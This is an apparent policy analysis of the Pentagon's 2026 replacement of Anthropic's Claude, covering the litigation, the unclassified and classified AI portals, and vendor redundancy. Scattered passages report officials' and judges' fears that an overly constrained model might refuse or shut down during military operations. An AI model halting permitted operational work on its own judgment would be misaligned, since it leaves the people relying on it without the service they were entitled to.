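The migration therefore missed the deadline that Michael had been fairly confident of meeting. Six months after the order was August 27. Perez, reporting for MeriTalk, gave the limit as 180 days, which would end only about a week later if counted from the formal designation in early March. Finishing 90% of a large change to classified software in a little over six months is arguably quick, and the slippage was small. The September figure does not show whether the last tenth met the new target. That tenth may also have been the hardest part, if officials had moved the easier systems first.

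It is unclear whether Michael's 90% refers to systems, users or the volume of work, and these would give different answers if Maven was much larger than everything else. The figure also gives little information about how the work was divided afterward. Assuming it refers to the volume of work and the remaining 10% was still on Claude, the effective number of vendors would have been 1.2 if one new model had taken over all of the 90%, or 3.6 if three had shared it equally. Michael said that Maven users had tried both ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, so the number was probably higher than 1.2, but he didn't say how much each was used.

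The State Department's StateChat, which already supported more than one model, had switched by mid-March. Its work was unclassified and Maven's was much more sensitive, so comparing the two overstates the benefit of preparation. Still, the gap between a couple of weeks and more than six months gives some idea of how much time an agency can save when its system already supports another model and it doesn't have to start with a contract.

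### Whether the replacements were as good

The most favorable account of the new models comes from Michael, who had a strong incentive to present the migration as a success. He said in September that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either, but he gave no test results. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, because OpenAI was supplying new versions while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's.

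By contrast, one official who uses the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform told Vincent that tasks that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. But the official blamed the platform, which could not run custom agents or work inside an email inbox. A government version of Claude with the same restrictions might have been just as slow, so this is weak evidence that the replacement models were worse.

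Even an equally good model can cause mistakes during a changeover. Every model has its own weaknesses, and users learn by trial and error which prompts go badly and which answers to double-check. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too much), was concerned that it would be slightly worse in the early stages. Staff might keep checking for Claude's typical errors while the new model made different ones. This was a prediction, and the Pentagon declined to discuss details of the transition with Scientific American.

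Michael acknowledged in March that the models had different strengths. He considered Claude particularly good at coding, for example. The staff who had built the most elaborate workflows around Claude had the most to lose.

The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran while waiting for a replacement, so for several months it relied on a company that Hegseth had declared a national security risk. The two positions could be consistent, since a supplier can be safe enough to use for six months but too risky to keep for years. Because Claude was phased out gradually, the case did not test a sudden loss. If Claude had stopped working on February 27, or if officials had learned that someone had tampered with it, the Pentagon would have had no other frontier model ready on its classified networks.

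### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the laws were separate sources of authority. The company challenged the designation made under the first, a defense procurement statute, before Judge Rita Lin in the federal district court in San Francisco. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

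Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on March 26. In early April the department was still obtaining much of its vital AI from Anthropic. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the department obtains vital AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

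On August 27, six months after Trump's order, Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record for its actions "slim." According to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views and denied it the process that the Fifth Amendment requires. She struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

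Lin's ruling did not force the Pentagon to keep Claude. The Pentagon could still decide that Anthropic's restrictions made the model unsuitable and buy another (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The migration continued, and a week after the ruling a senior official reaffirmed the blacklist, although the administration was not entirely united on Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

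The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate." The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system, extract its data or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its operation. Anthropic argued that this required hostile intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority disagreed and said that the company's actions mattered, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority's reading did not fit Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind.

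Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised a "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. A similar prospect had alarmed Michael in January. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas also worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Concerns about unpredictability and opacity apply about equally to the models that replaced Claude. The concerns specific to Anthropic were its contract restrictions and the government's loss of trust in it.

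The courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about motive, since the D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the full court instead of a panel of three. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors," as Vincent reported in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November.

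### What a second vendor would have changed

Michael concluded that the Pentagon would "never again" be "single-threaded," or dependent on one model. He gave two reasons. The first, redundancy, relates to the dispute. The second was that the lead among AI companies can change every month, or even every week, so a department tied to one developer could end up with an outdated product even without a dispute. In September he called the reliance on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic."

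Suppose a second developer's model had been running inside Maven in January, with its approvals complete and some analysts using it every day. Michael's worst case, a refusal in the middle of a raid, would have been much less frightening because staff could have switched to the other model. The Pentagon would not have needed six months to leave a supplier it distrusted. By the time it had to switch, it would already have known which prompts and workflows needed rewriting.

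But the second model would have had to do the same jobs. Rand Waldron, an executive at Oracle, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, told Nextgov/FCW that officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers. He expected different models to be best for coding, data analysis, supply chains and targeting. Michael also said that each model had strengths for different missions. If each of the four models served a different mission, none would be a backup for another, so the promise never to be single-threaded needs to apply to each important workflow.

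In March, however, Michael said he wanted every option at first but might narrow them over time, because the models could become more alike as they learn from similar work. If they did, switching between them would be easier, but they might also share more weaknesses.

Adding a second developer would not have changed how much the Pentagon depended on Palantir and Amazon. The Pentagon deepened its commitment to Palantir in March by making Maven a "program of record," a status that makes it easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). That may have been sensible, since a shared platform probably made Claude easier to replace, but it also means the dispute made the Pentagon more dependent on one integrator even as it became less dependent on a single developer.

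A second vendor would not have prevented the loss of Claude either, because the government caused it. Anthropic refused to change its terms, but it did not cut off the military, and it went to court to reverse the ban. Pentagon officials would answer that the terms made the supply unreliable. Even so, the military's own leaders made the decision, and they had gentler options. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

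This makes the case an odd basis for estimating how often a vendor will fail. A spare model makes losing a vendor less disruptive, whoever is responsible. When the customer is responsible, it may also make the loss more likely, because leaders who know they have a substitute can ban a supplier more readily. They had to allow six months to remove Claude because it was the only model in place, but with a second model they might have removed it in a week.

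### Pressure on suppliers

A customer that can leave has more power over its suppliers, and it can use that power to make them drop safeguards. If a developer expects a competitor to accept whatever terms it refuses, it would lose the contract by refusing and might not change what the military does. Signs of this appeared in 2026. According to Scientific American, OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted flexibility. Michael said in March that he wanted to give every company exactly the same terms, and by May, by his account, eight companies had promised to allow "all lawful use cases."

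Besides competition, OpenAI faced a backlash from the public and its own staff, which led it to hastily add surveillance guardrails of the kind Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon's first replacement for Claude therefore came with a version of one of the limits the Pentagon had objected to, which complicates the story of a customer using one supplier to break another's rules.

Alternatives could even make a government more tolerant of a supplier's limits. Officials treated Anthropic's terms as a danger to operations partly because no other model was available. With a substitute running, they could have used Claude for the work its terms allowed and another model for the rest. It is uncertain whether that would have satisfied them. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its views, and a second model would not have removed that motive.

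The D.C. Circuit's decision may matter more than the number of vendors. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, said the law as now interpreted is a potentially coercive tool, and Anthropic argues in its petition that companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Both have a commercial interest in a narrower reading. Thayer answers that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military must be able to demand more from a supplier it can't do without.

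If the decision stands, it creates a common cause of failure besides hacking and outages. A defense secretary who decided that limits on military use of AI models were unreasonable could make several developers that set such limits unacceptable at once. Giving every developer the same terms avoids this only as long as they all accept them.

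## Adding a second and third model: GenAI.mil and USAi

Officials who defended a single cloud vendor in 2018 argued that each extra vendor would tie up scarce technical staff. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI work, offers some evidence on whether that holds for AI models. When it launched on December 9, 2025, staff could use only Google's Gemini, the first of several frontier models planned for the site, according to the CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The Pentagon added both OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026.

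### Gemini took weeks and the others took months

Joshua Marcuse, who works for Google's public sector business, writes in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, that the portal debuted 54 days after the order to launch it. ChatGPT took nearly four times as long. OpenAI announced its plans on February 9 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and staff could first use the product 203 days later.

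Grok joined GenAI.mil about eight months after the Pentagon agreed to add it. The agreement came at around the time the portal opened, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described Grok as already on the site. But *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes officials as saying that it joined on August 31, so the February article probably mistook an agreement for a launch.

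If a shared portal means that much of the work only has to be done once, the second model should be quicker to add than the first, but here it was much slower. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Marcuse counts from a launch order and Google may have done some of its security work before then. Google was also one of the Pentagon's four JWCC cloud companies, so it already knew how to host military data. In the same months, OpenAI and xAI were also helping to replace Claude on the classified networks, which may have occupied some of the same people.

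The delay is still informative because it surprised people close to the project. On June 16, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was about three weeks away, but it took 11 weeks. An agency that plans to sign a backup vendor only once its main one is in trouble should probably not rely on the backup's promised date.

### The work between contract and use

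A former defense official who took part in the testing told Nextgov/FCW that preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil was "arduous." Sensitive data can't go to the commercial version, so engineers build a separate environment for the model and find the computing power to run it. They track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on, and try to anticipate what users will ask. While DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the military's networks, looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

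| Step | What it involves on GenAI.mil | Repeated for each developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A separate environment with enough computing power | Yes |
| Security testing | DISA builds the environment and the NSA attacks it | Yes |
| Approval | IL5 accreditation for sensitive unclassified data | Yes |
| Identity | Tracking users and what each may see | Partly |
| Data connections | Compiling the data the model may use | Partly |
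| Training | Live and on-demand courses | Yes |
| Monitoring | Watching for leaks, misuse and faults | Partly |

The "partly" entries are a judgment about how such systems usually work. A portal can keep one list of staff and one login, but each product still needs its own file permissions for each person. Documents cleaned up for Gemini don't need cleaning again for ChatGPT, but the connection has to be built and tested again. The portal can also record who opened which product, but faults inside ChatGPT will look different from faults inside Grok. Training is also less shared than it could be. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Pentagon offers separate training for each platform.

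So a shared portal does least to reduce the steps that look expensive. Their actual cost is hard to estimate. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced ChatGPT's IL5 accreditation without giving its cost. The developers' $200 million contract ceilings don't help with an estimate because they cover far more than security approval.

Cameron Stanley, who now leads the CDAO, said in summer 2026 that getting an authority to operate can take up to two years, long enough for a model to be outdated when staff receive it (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). By that better benchmark, seven or eight months for ChatGPT and Grok was fast. The Pentagon is piloting AI agents that write the compliance documents, which could save staff a lot of writing for each added vendor, but NSA staff would still need to attack each new environment.

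Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, whose approvals FedScoop called "often lengthy" in 2025. That year FedRAMP began prioritizing AI chat services in 20x, a faster route that relies more on automated evidence and less on long written submissions. This should make it easier to add a second vendor for civilian work. The faster route alone would not have put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, because IL5 has its own requirements.

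Adding a new version of an approved product seems to take much less work than adding a new developer. On May 19, 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the Pentagon and the public on the same day, which Marcuse calls unprecedented. Most of the work apparently comes when a developer first joins, and it carries over to every later model from that company. But a same-day release leaves the customer little time for its own tests. Grok's outburst in 2025 followed an update, so a product that was safe when officials approved it can behave differently a few months later.

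The approval work does multiply when the Pentagon wants several models at several levels of secrecy. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September that frontier models would also be deployed on the secret, top secret and special access networks, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. If every model needs its own approval on each of those networks and on the unclassified one, using one model from each of three developers takes 12 approvals, compared with four for a single developer. Some of the evidence for one approval will be reusable for the next, but Breaking Defense noted that clearance for secret data is much harder to get than clearance for GenAI.mil.

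### Two million users, but of which model?

In February, the Department of War announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that the platform had passed one million users. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.2 million in April and 1.5 million in June, the latter a figure Michael gave the Hudson Institute. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at close to 1.7 million by early July.

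| Date in 2026 | Reported users | Models on the portal |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | More than 1 million | Gemini |
| April 23 | More than 1.2 million | Gemini |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | Gemini |
| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million | Gemini |
| August 31 | 1.7 million | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |
| September 24 | More than 2 million in one week | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |

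The last two rows conflict. Mazol told a conference on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used the portal. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. Mazol may have been repeating the number officials had quoted since July. The weekly figure may also double-count people who opened both ChatGPT and Gemini.

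These counts are also a poor measure of how heavily people use the site. In June Michael said the 1.5 million used AI every day. Three months later Mazol put the number of near-daily users at about half a million, so Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever logged in. The figures for the total workforce also differ. Mazol used 3 million and Michael 3.5 million, while Marcuse's statement that 1.7 million was over 42% of the total implies about 4 million.

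How usage is split between the models matters more for resilience, and none of these officials reported it. Until August 31, all prompts went to Gemini, including the 57 million that CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported in May, so the portal's effective number of vendors was one. It could still be close to one. If ChatGPT and Grok each took 10% of the work, the effective number would be 1.5, and models added to an established tool don't always get that much.

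Whether ChatGPT and Grok could take over from Gemini also depends on computing power. The Department of War said ChatGPT Mil was built to support more than 3 million people. In September, however, Stanley told the conference that "we don't have the capacity" for AI that companies are putting into everything, and that the shortage affected the whole industry. A standby model needs enough spare chips to take on the failed model's work. If the Pentagon can barely supply its current users, ChatGPT might be approved, connected and familiar to staff but still too slow to use when Gemini failed.

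That would be more of a nuisance than a disaster, because the portal handles document-heavy military work such as personnel, logistics and contracting. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's work as saying that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, and reports that OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat.

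### A dollar for the contract and a free place to test

On the civilian side, the General Services Administration (GSA) has made it much faster and cheaper for agencies to sign an extra vendor. In August 2025 it added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of products with pre-negotiated contract terms. Without the schedule, an agency would ordinarily spend months negotiating terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). A week later GSA (2025) announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1, one of its OneGov deals, which set a single price for the whole government.

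A $1 price gets people using a model but doesn't cover connecting it to an agency's records or checking its security. FedScoop reported that by 2026 millions of federal employees were using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under deals that were about to expire. A GSA official said some sellers had already agreed to extend their offers. Anthropic's deal was due to end on October 31. FedScoop also reported that one agency planned an award to keep "vital" services going for six months afterward, although contracting experts questioned its justification.

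A service that cost an agency a dollar in 2025 had become vital by the following autumn. Vendor lock-in usually starts this way, and taking three cheap offers instead of one doesn't prevent it if different teams come to depend on different products. The agency then has to negotiate three renewals, and none of those teams can easily switch.

GSA's multi-model platform, USAi, addresses the separate problem of finding out whether a second model is any good. It grew out of GSAi, an internal chatbot that gave GSA staff access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free way for agencies to try chat, coding and summarizing tools before buying them. An agency can run its own documents through several models there to learn which would be an acceptable substitute.

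USAi also has dashboards that track usage. If they separate usage by model, an agency could use them to calculate its effective number of vendors. But before running a benefits system on a model it had tried on USAi, the agency would still have to connect that system to its own records and approve it.

### Dropping Claude in days

The order to stop using Anthropic, which came on Friday, February 27, 2026, tested these arrangements. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had given Claude to all its workers only in December, disabled access at once. It urged staff to use products such as ChatGPT and Gemini instead, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. On Monday, March 2, the Treasury secretary announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products (Salcedo, 2026, *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts,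 Bessent Says*). The State Department was already switching StateChat to another model that week.

StateChat's common interface probably explains much of State's speed, because staff kept using the same chatbot while engineers changed the model behind it. It doesn't explain the speed at Treasury or HHS. Treasury's engineers switched to different tools, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and a department spokesman told FedScoop that they were also testing Grok. Software code isn't tied to the model that helped write it, and an engineer can run the code to see whether it works. At HHS, people who had been typing questions into one chatbot could type them into another.

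All three departments seem to have had another product that staff could already use, and this probably mattered more than the common interface. An agency with two separately approved chatbots could have switched by emailing staff, whereas an agency with a common interface but only one approved model would have had nothing to switch to.

The speed is also partly misleading, since turning Claude off is much easier than replacing it. HHS cut off the chatbot within days, but for systems with Anthropic's models built in, it only told its divisions to plan. The quick switches involve chat and coding, where a person reads each answer and can adjust to how a new model responds, which nobody does when a model sorts thousands of claims overnight.

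### What a gateway can swap

For systems of that kind, engineers often put a gateway between an agency's software and the models. The software sends each request to the gateway in a standard format. The gateway checks who is asking and what they may see, records the request, converts it to the chosen model's format, and returns the answer. An administrator can switch models by changing a setting in the gateway, without anyone having to rewrite the applications that use it.

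GenAI.mil appears to be more loosely integrated. At first it "hosted a link" to Gemini, in Lopez's description, and staff can now pick from three products. Each has its own tools for saving repeated work, such as custom GPTs and projects in ChatGPT and playbooks and workspaces in Grok. By the summer, before ChatGPT and Grok arrived, users had built 100,000 custom agents on the portal. If the Pentagon removed Gemini, staff would still have the website and two other models, but they would probably have to rebuild many of those agents. An official told Vincent that the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock," but offering three separate products through one website does only a little to prevent it.

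Even a true gateway swaps only the model, and much of what an agency has built, most obviously its prompts, depends on how a particular model behaves. A prompt that reliably gets a table of dates from Claude may get a paragraph from GPT-4.1, and a program that expects a table will then fail or, worse, read the wrong date. The agency's existing test results also apply only to the old model. If the agency has kept a set of real questions with known good answers, it can test the new model on them before the switch; otherwise, it will learn about problems from users' complaints.

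Agents are more fragile because they carry out many steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 90% of ten-step tasks without a mistake. A replacement that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish only about 74%, even though the difference might hardly be noticeable in a chat. Agents also send commands to other software, and two models may fill in the same command differently.

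Fine-tuning is the hardest thing to move. An agency fine-tunes a model by using its own examples to adjust some of the model's weights or add new ones. Those changes work only in that model. To get the same behavior from another developer's model, the agency has to tune that model too, which it can do only if it kept the examples and the new developer allows tuning.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, has tried to prevent vendor lock-in through contracts. Its memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), directs agencies to include terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear licensing and pricing. Agencies must also bar vendors from training commercial AI on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. The memo applies to solicitations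 issued from about October 2025 and to older contracts extended after that, but it exempts national security systems, where the Pentagon's dependence on Claude did the most damage.

Data portability is the more useful of these protections. An agency that can take its documents, prompts, chat histories, tuning examples and test results to another vendor has most of what it needs to start again. Model portability is much less useful for frontier models, because developers are unlikely to give their weights to a departing customer. If one did, the agency would have another copy for someone to steal. Even with a portability clause, the agency would have to pay engineers to rebuild its agents.

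### When everything goes through one gateway

A gateway reduces the damage from losing a model, but it can also fail. Suppose that each of two models is available 99% of the time and that they fail independently. One model alone would be down for about 88 hours a year, and both would be down together for less than one hour. If the agency reaches both models through a gateway that is available 99.9% of the time, it would be without AI for nearly ten hours a year, almost all of them because of the gateway.

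That is still far better than 88 hours. But if the gateway is no more reliable than the models, the agency would lose slightly more time than it would with one model and a direct connection. Adding a third or fourth model behind the same gateway hardly helps. The Pentagon said in February that GenAI.mil had been up 100% of the time since launch, which is encouraging, but that covered only two months and a single model.

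A break-in at the gateway could do more harm than an outage. A gateway usually holds the credentials for every model and handles every request, so an intruder could read what staff send to all the vendors or alter the answers that come back. The three or four developers' own defenses would not prevent this. The agency has to secure the gateway at least as well as the most sensitive system that uses it.

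The office that runs a shared platform can also remove a vendor for every agency using it. GSA announced on February 27, the same day as Trump's order, that it was taking Anthropic off USAi. After a court blocked the order in March, GSA restored Anthropic's models to their earlier status and also offered them in its own chatbot. Central control made both the removal and the reversal easy.

The Pentagon is moving more of its work onto its own portal, GenAI.mil. According to the CDAO, it moved GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching military policy, there in June. The Air Force is also "phasing out legacy AI systems" from earlier experiments. Closing older systems saves money and leaves fewer systems to secure, but it also removes backups that staff might have used if the portal went down. Staff therefore need a tested way to reach at least one of the three models without the portal.

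## Eight classified-network agreements and what the companies share

On May 1, 2026, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its classified networks, it announced agreements to put AI from eight other companies on them. The first announcement covered SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and officials added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the eight train models, others rent out the computers that run them, and several are one another's customers, so losing one could disrupt the Pentagon more than if they were independent and interchangeable.

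### What the Pentagon disclosed

The department announced little beyond the companies' names. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will deploy their AI for "lawful operational use" at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. The department also promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock," but did not describe it. An official gave Vincent the same sentence in August, when ChatGPT and Grok joined the unclassified portal, so it may be stock language more than a description of a specific design.

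The department gave no contract values, start dates or model names. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing details. The outlet nevertheless reported that all eight companies' AI was approved for the networks, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that it was unclear how many had approval. DefenseScoop's caution seems right, because three weeks later Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed startup, still had no publicly available frontier model, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

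In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked why the department had chosen Reflection and whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms. She also asked how officials choose a model for a task and how they test different companies' models against each other. Her last two questions matter most for resilience, because officials can't know which model could replace another until they have compared them on the same work.

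A lawsuit has since made some contract documents public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They include OpenAI's February 27 amendment for classified networks, but not the equivalent documents for Google or xAI. One version of OpenAI's contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates." According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the final contract has no such clause.

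The public terms suggest that the models may not be easy to swap. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company keeps full discretion over its "safety stack," the software that checks how people use its models. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If both accounts are right, ChatGPT might refuse a task that Gemini would do. OpenAI also said in March that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use its services. Unless that has changed, the NSA has one fewer possible backup than the rest of the military.

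### Two models in use by September

By September 2026, officials had publicly confirmed that two of the eight companies' models were in use for classified work. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that Maven users had tried ChatGPT and Grok. Google has confirmed that it has a classified contract, and the Pentagon was testing its model in June, but a contract and testing are weaker evidence than regular use. Around the time of the May announcement, Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said he wanted more models on GenAI.mil at IL6 and IL7 and expected additional ones within a few months, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. ChatGPT and Grok arrived in August, but at IL5, and in September officials still described the classified versions as planned.

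Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on October 16, more than five months after the agreement. Turing Post describes Beam as text-only, so it can't interpret satellite or drone images itself. This limits what it could take over in a system like Maven.

A model can also be authorized for a classified network and go unused there for a long time. In early 2025 DISA authorized OpenAI's models for secret data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and they were also authorized in Microsoft's top secret cloud, according to Microsoft (2025). Yet in February 2026 they were apparently not much of a backup, since Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) described Claude as the only model available in the military's most sensitive systems. Both accounts can be true if nobody had connected OpenAI's models to those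 systems. OpenAI has also said that it initially held back from a classified contract because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

### Who does what

Michael divided the companies into open-source developers, proprietary developers and infrastructure companies. OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection are on the list for the models they train. AWS, Microsoft and Oracle are on it mainly as hosts, although Amazon and Microsoft also train some models. Google does both, training Gemini and running Google Distributed Cloud, which received IL6 authorization in May 2025 and already had approval for top secret data, according to Palmer (2025). NVIDIA makes the chips that much of the industry uses and also offers the Nemotron family of models.

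By this count, the Pentagon has five main sources of models and four hosts, with Google in both groups. If it lost OpenAI, it could not use Oracle's cloud as a replacement, because Oracle is a host and not a main source of models.

xAI is hard to follow because it goes by several names. The Pentagon made its 2025 award to xAI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI the following February, as Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, reported, which is why the May list has SpaceX on it. AWS sells the model as SpaceXAI's Grok. On GenAI.mil the Department of War calls it "Starshield AI's Grok for Government," and NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* identifies that product as SpaceX's. Anyone who counts vendors by name could count this developer four times.

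The purchase also put Grok in the same company as Musk's rockets and Starlink satellites, as Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* notes. Another quarrel like Trump and Musk's in 2025 could now endanger both an AI model and a satellite service.

### Shared clouds, chips and software

The table below covers the models of the five developers on the May list, plus Claude for comparison. It includes only links that a company, an official or a news report has documented. Entries in the same row may describe different deployments. For example, GPT is available on Azure and in Maven, but Maven's copy may not run on Azure.

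| Model | Cloud host for government | Chips | Software staff reach it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Microsoft, Amazon | Unclear | Maven, GenAI.mil |
| Grok (SpaceX) | Amazon | Unclear | Maven, GenAI.mil |
| Gemini (Google) | Google | NVIDIA | GenAI.mil |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | Amazon | Unclear | Unclear |
| Beam (Reflection) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude (Anthropic), before its removal | Amazon | Unclear | Maven |

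Amazon is in four of the six rows. In June 2026 OpenAI's and NVIDIA's models received approval for sensitive unclassified data on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Amazon added Grok to its government version of Bedrock in August (AWS, 2026). Anthropic had reached the classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also sell through Amazon for classified work, so the Pentagon may have replaced Claude with a model on the same cloud. OpenAI is less dependent on a single cloud than the other developers because Microsoft can also host its models.

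Chips are another shared dependence, though a less urgent one. According to Google Cloud, Gemini runs on NVIDIA chips when customers host it in their own data centers, including "air-gapped" ones with no outside connection. Those chips would keep working if NVIDIA stopped shipping new ones. The more likely problems are a shortage that delays every developer's expansion, or a flaw in the chips or their software that an attacker could use against several models.

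The developers also rent computing power from one another. Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 for access to NVIDIA chips in its Colossus 2 data center. Either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic and Google have made similar agreements with SpaceX, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). If SpaceX ended the arrangement, Reflection might struggle to train its next model, but a copy of Beam already on a military server would still run. Reflection has since signed a smaller deal with another supplier, Nebius.

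Palantir is not among the eight companies, so the agreements leave the Pentagon's dependence on Maven as it was.

### Three models on one host

Suppose an intelligence office uses GPT, Grok and Nemotron, all hosted on Bedrock. An analyst gives each model the same 40-page report and asks when a meeting took place. Two answer March 3 and the third March 13, so the analyst checks the report. Lopez described this sort of benefit when he wrote that GenAI.mil's users could now get "a first, second and third opinion." If one developer withdraws its model, the analyst still has the other two.

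If an administrator's mistake locks everyone out of the office's Amazon account, the analyst loses all three models at once. An intruder who steals the administrator's login may be able to read whatever the office has stored in that account, whichever model it was for. AWS can route requests for Grok between two government regions, which helps if a data center fails but not if an intruder has a valid login for both. Even if the models were on three separate clouds, a fault in Maven would cut off access to all of them if the analyst still reached them through Maven.

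### What separate hosting would cost

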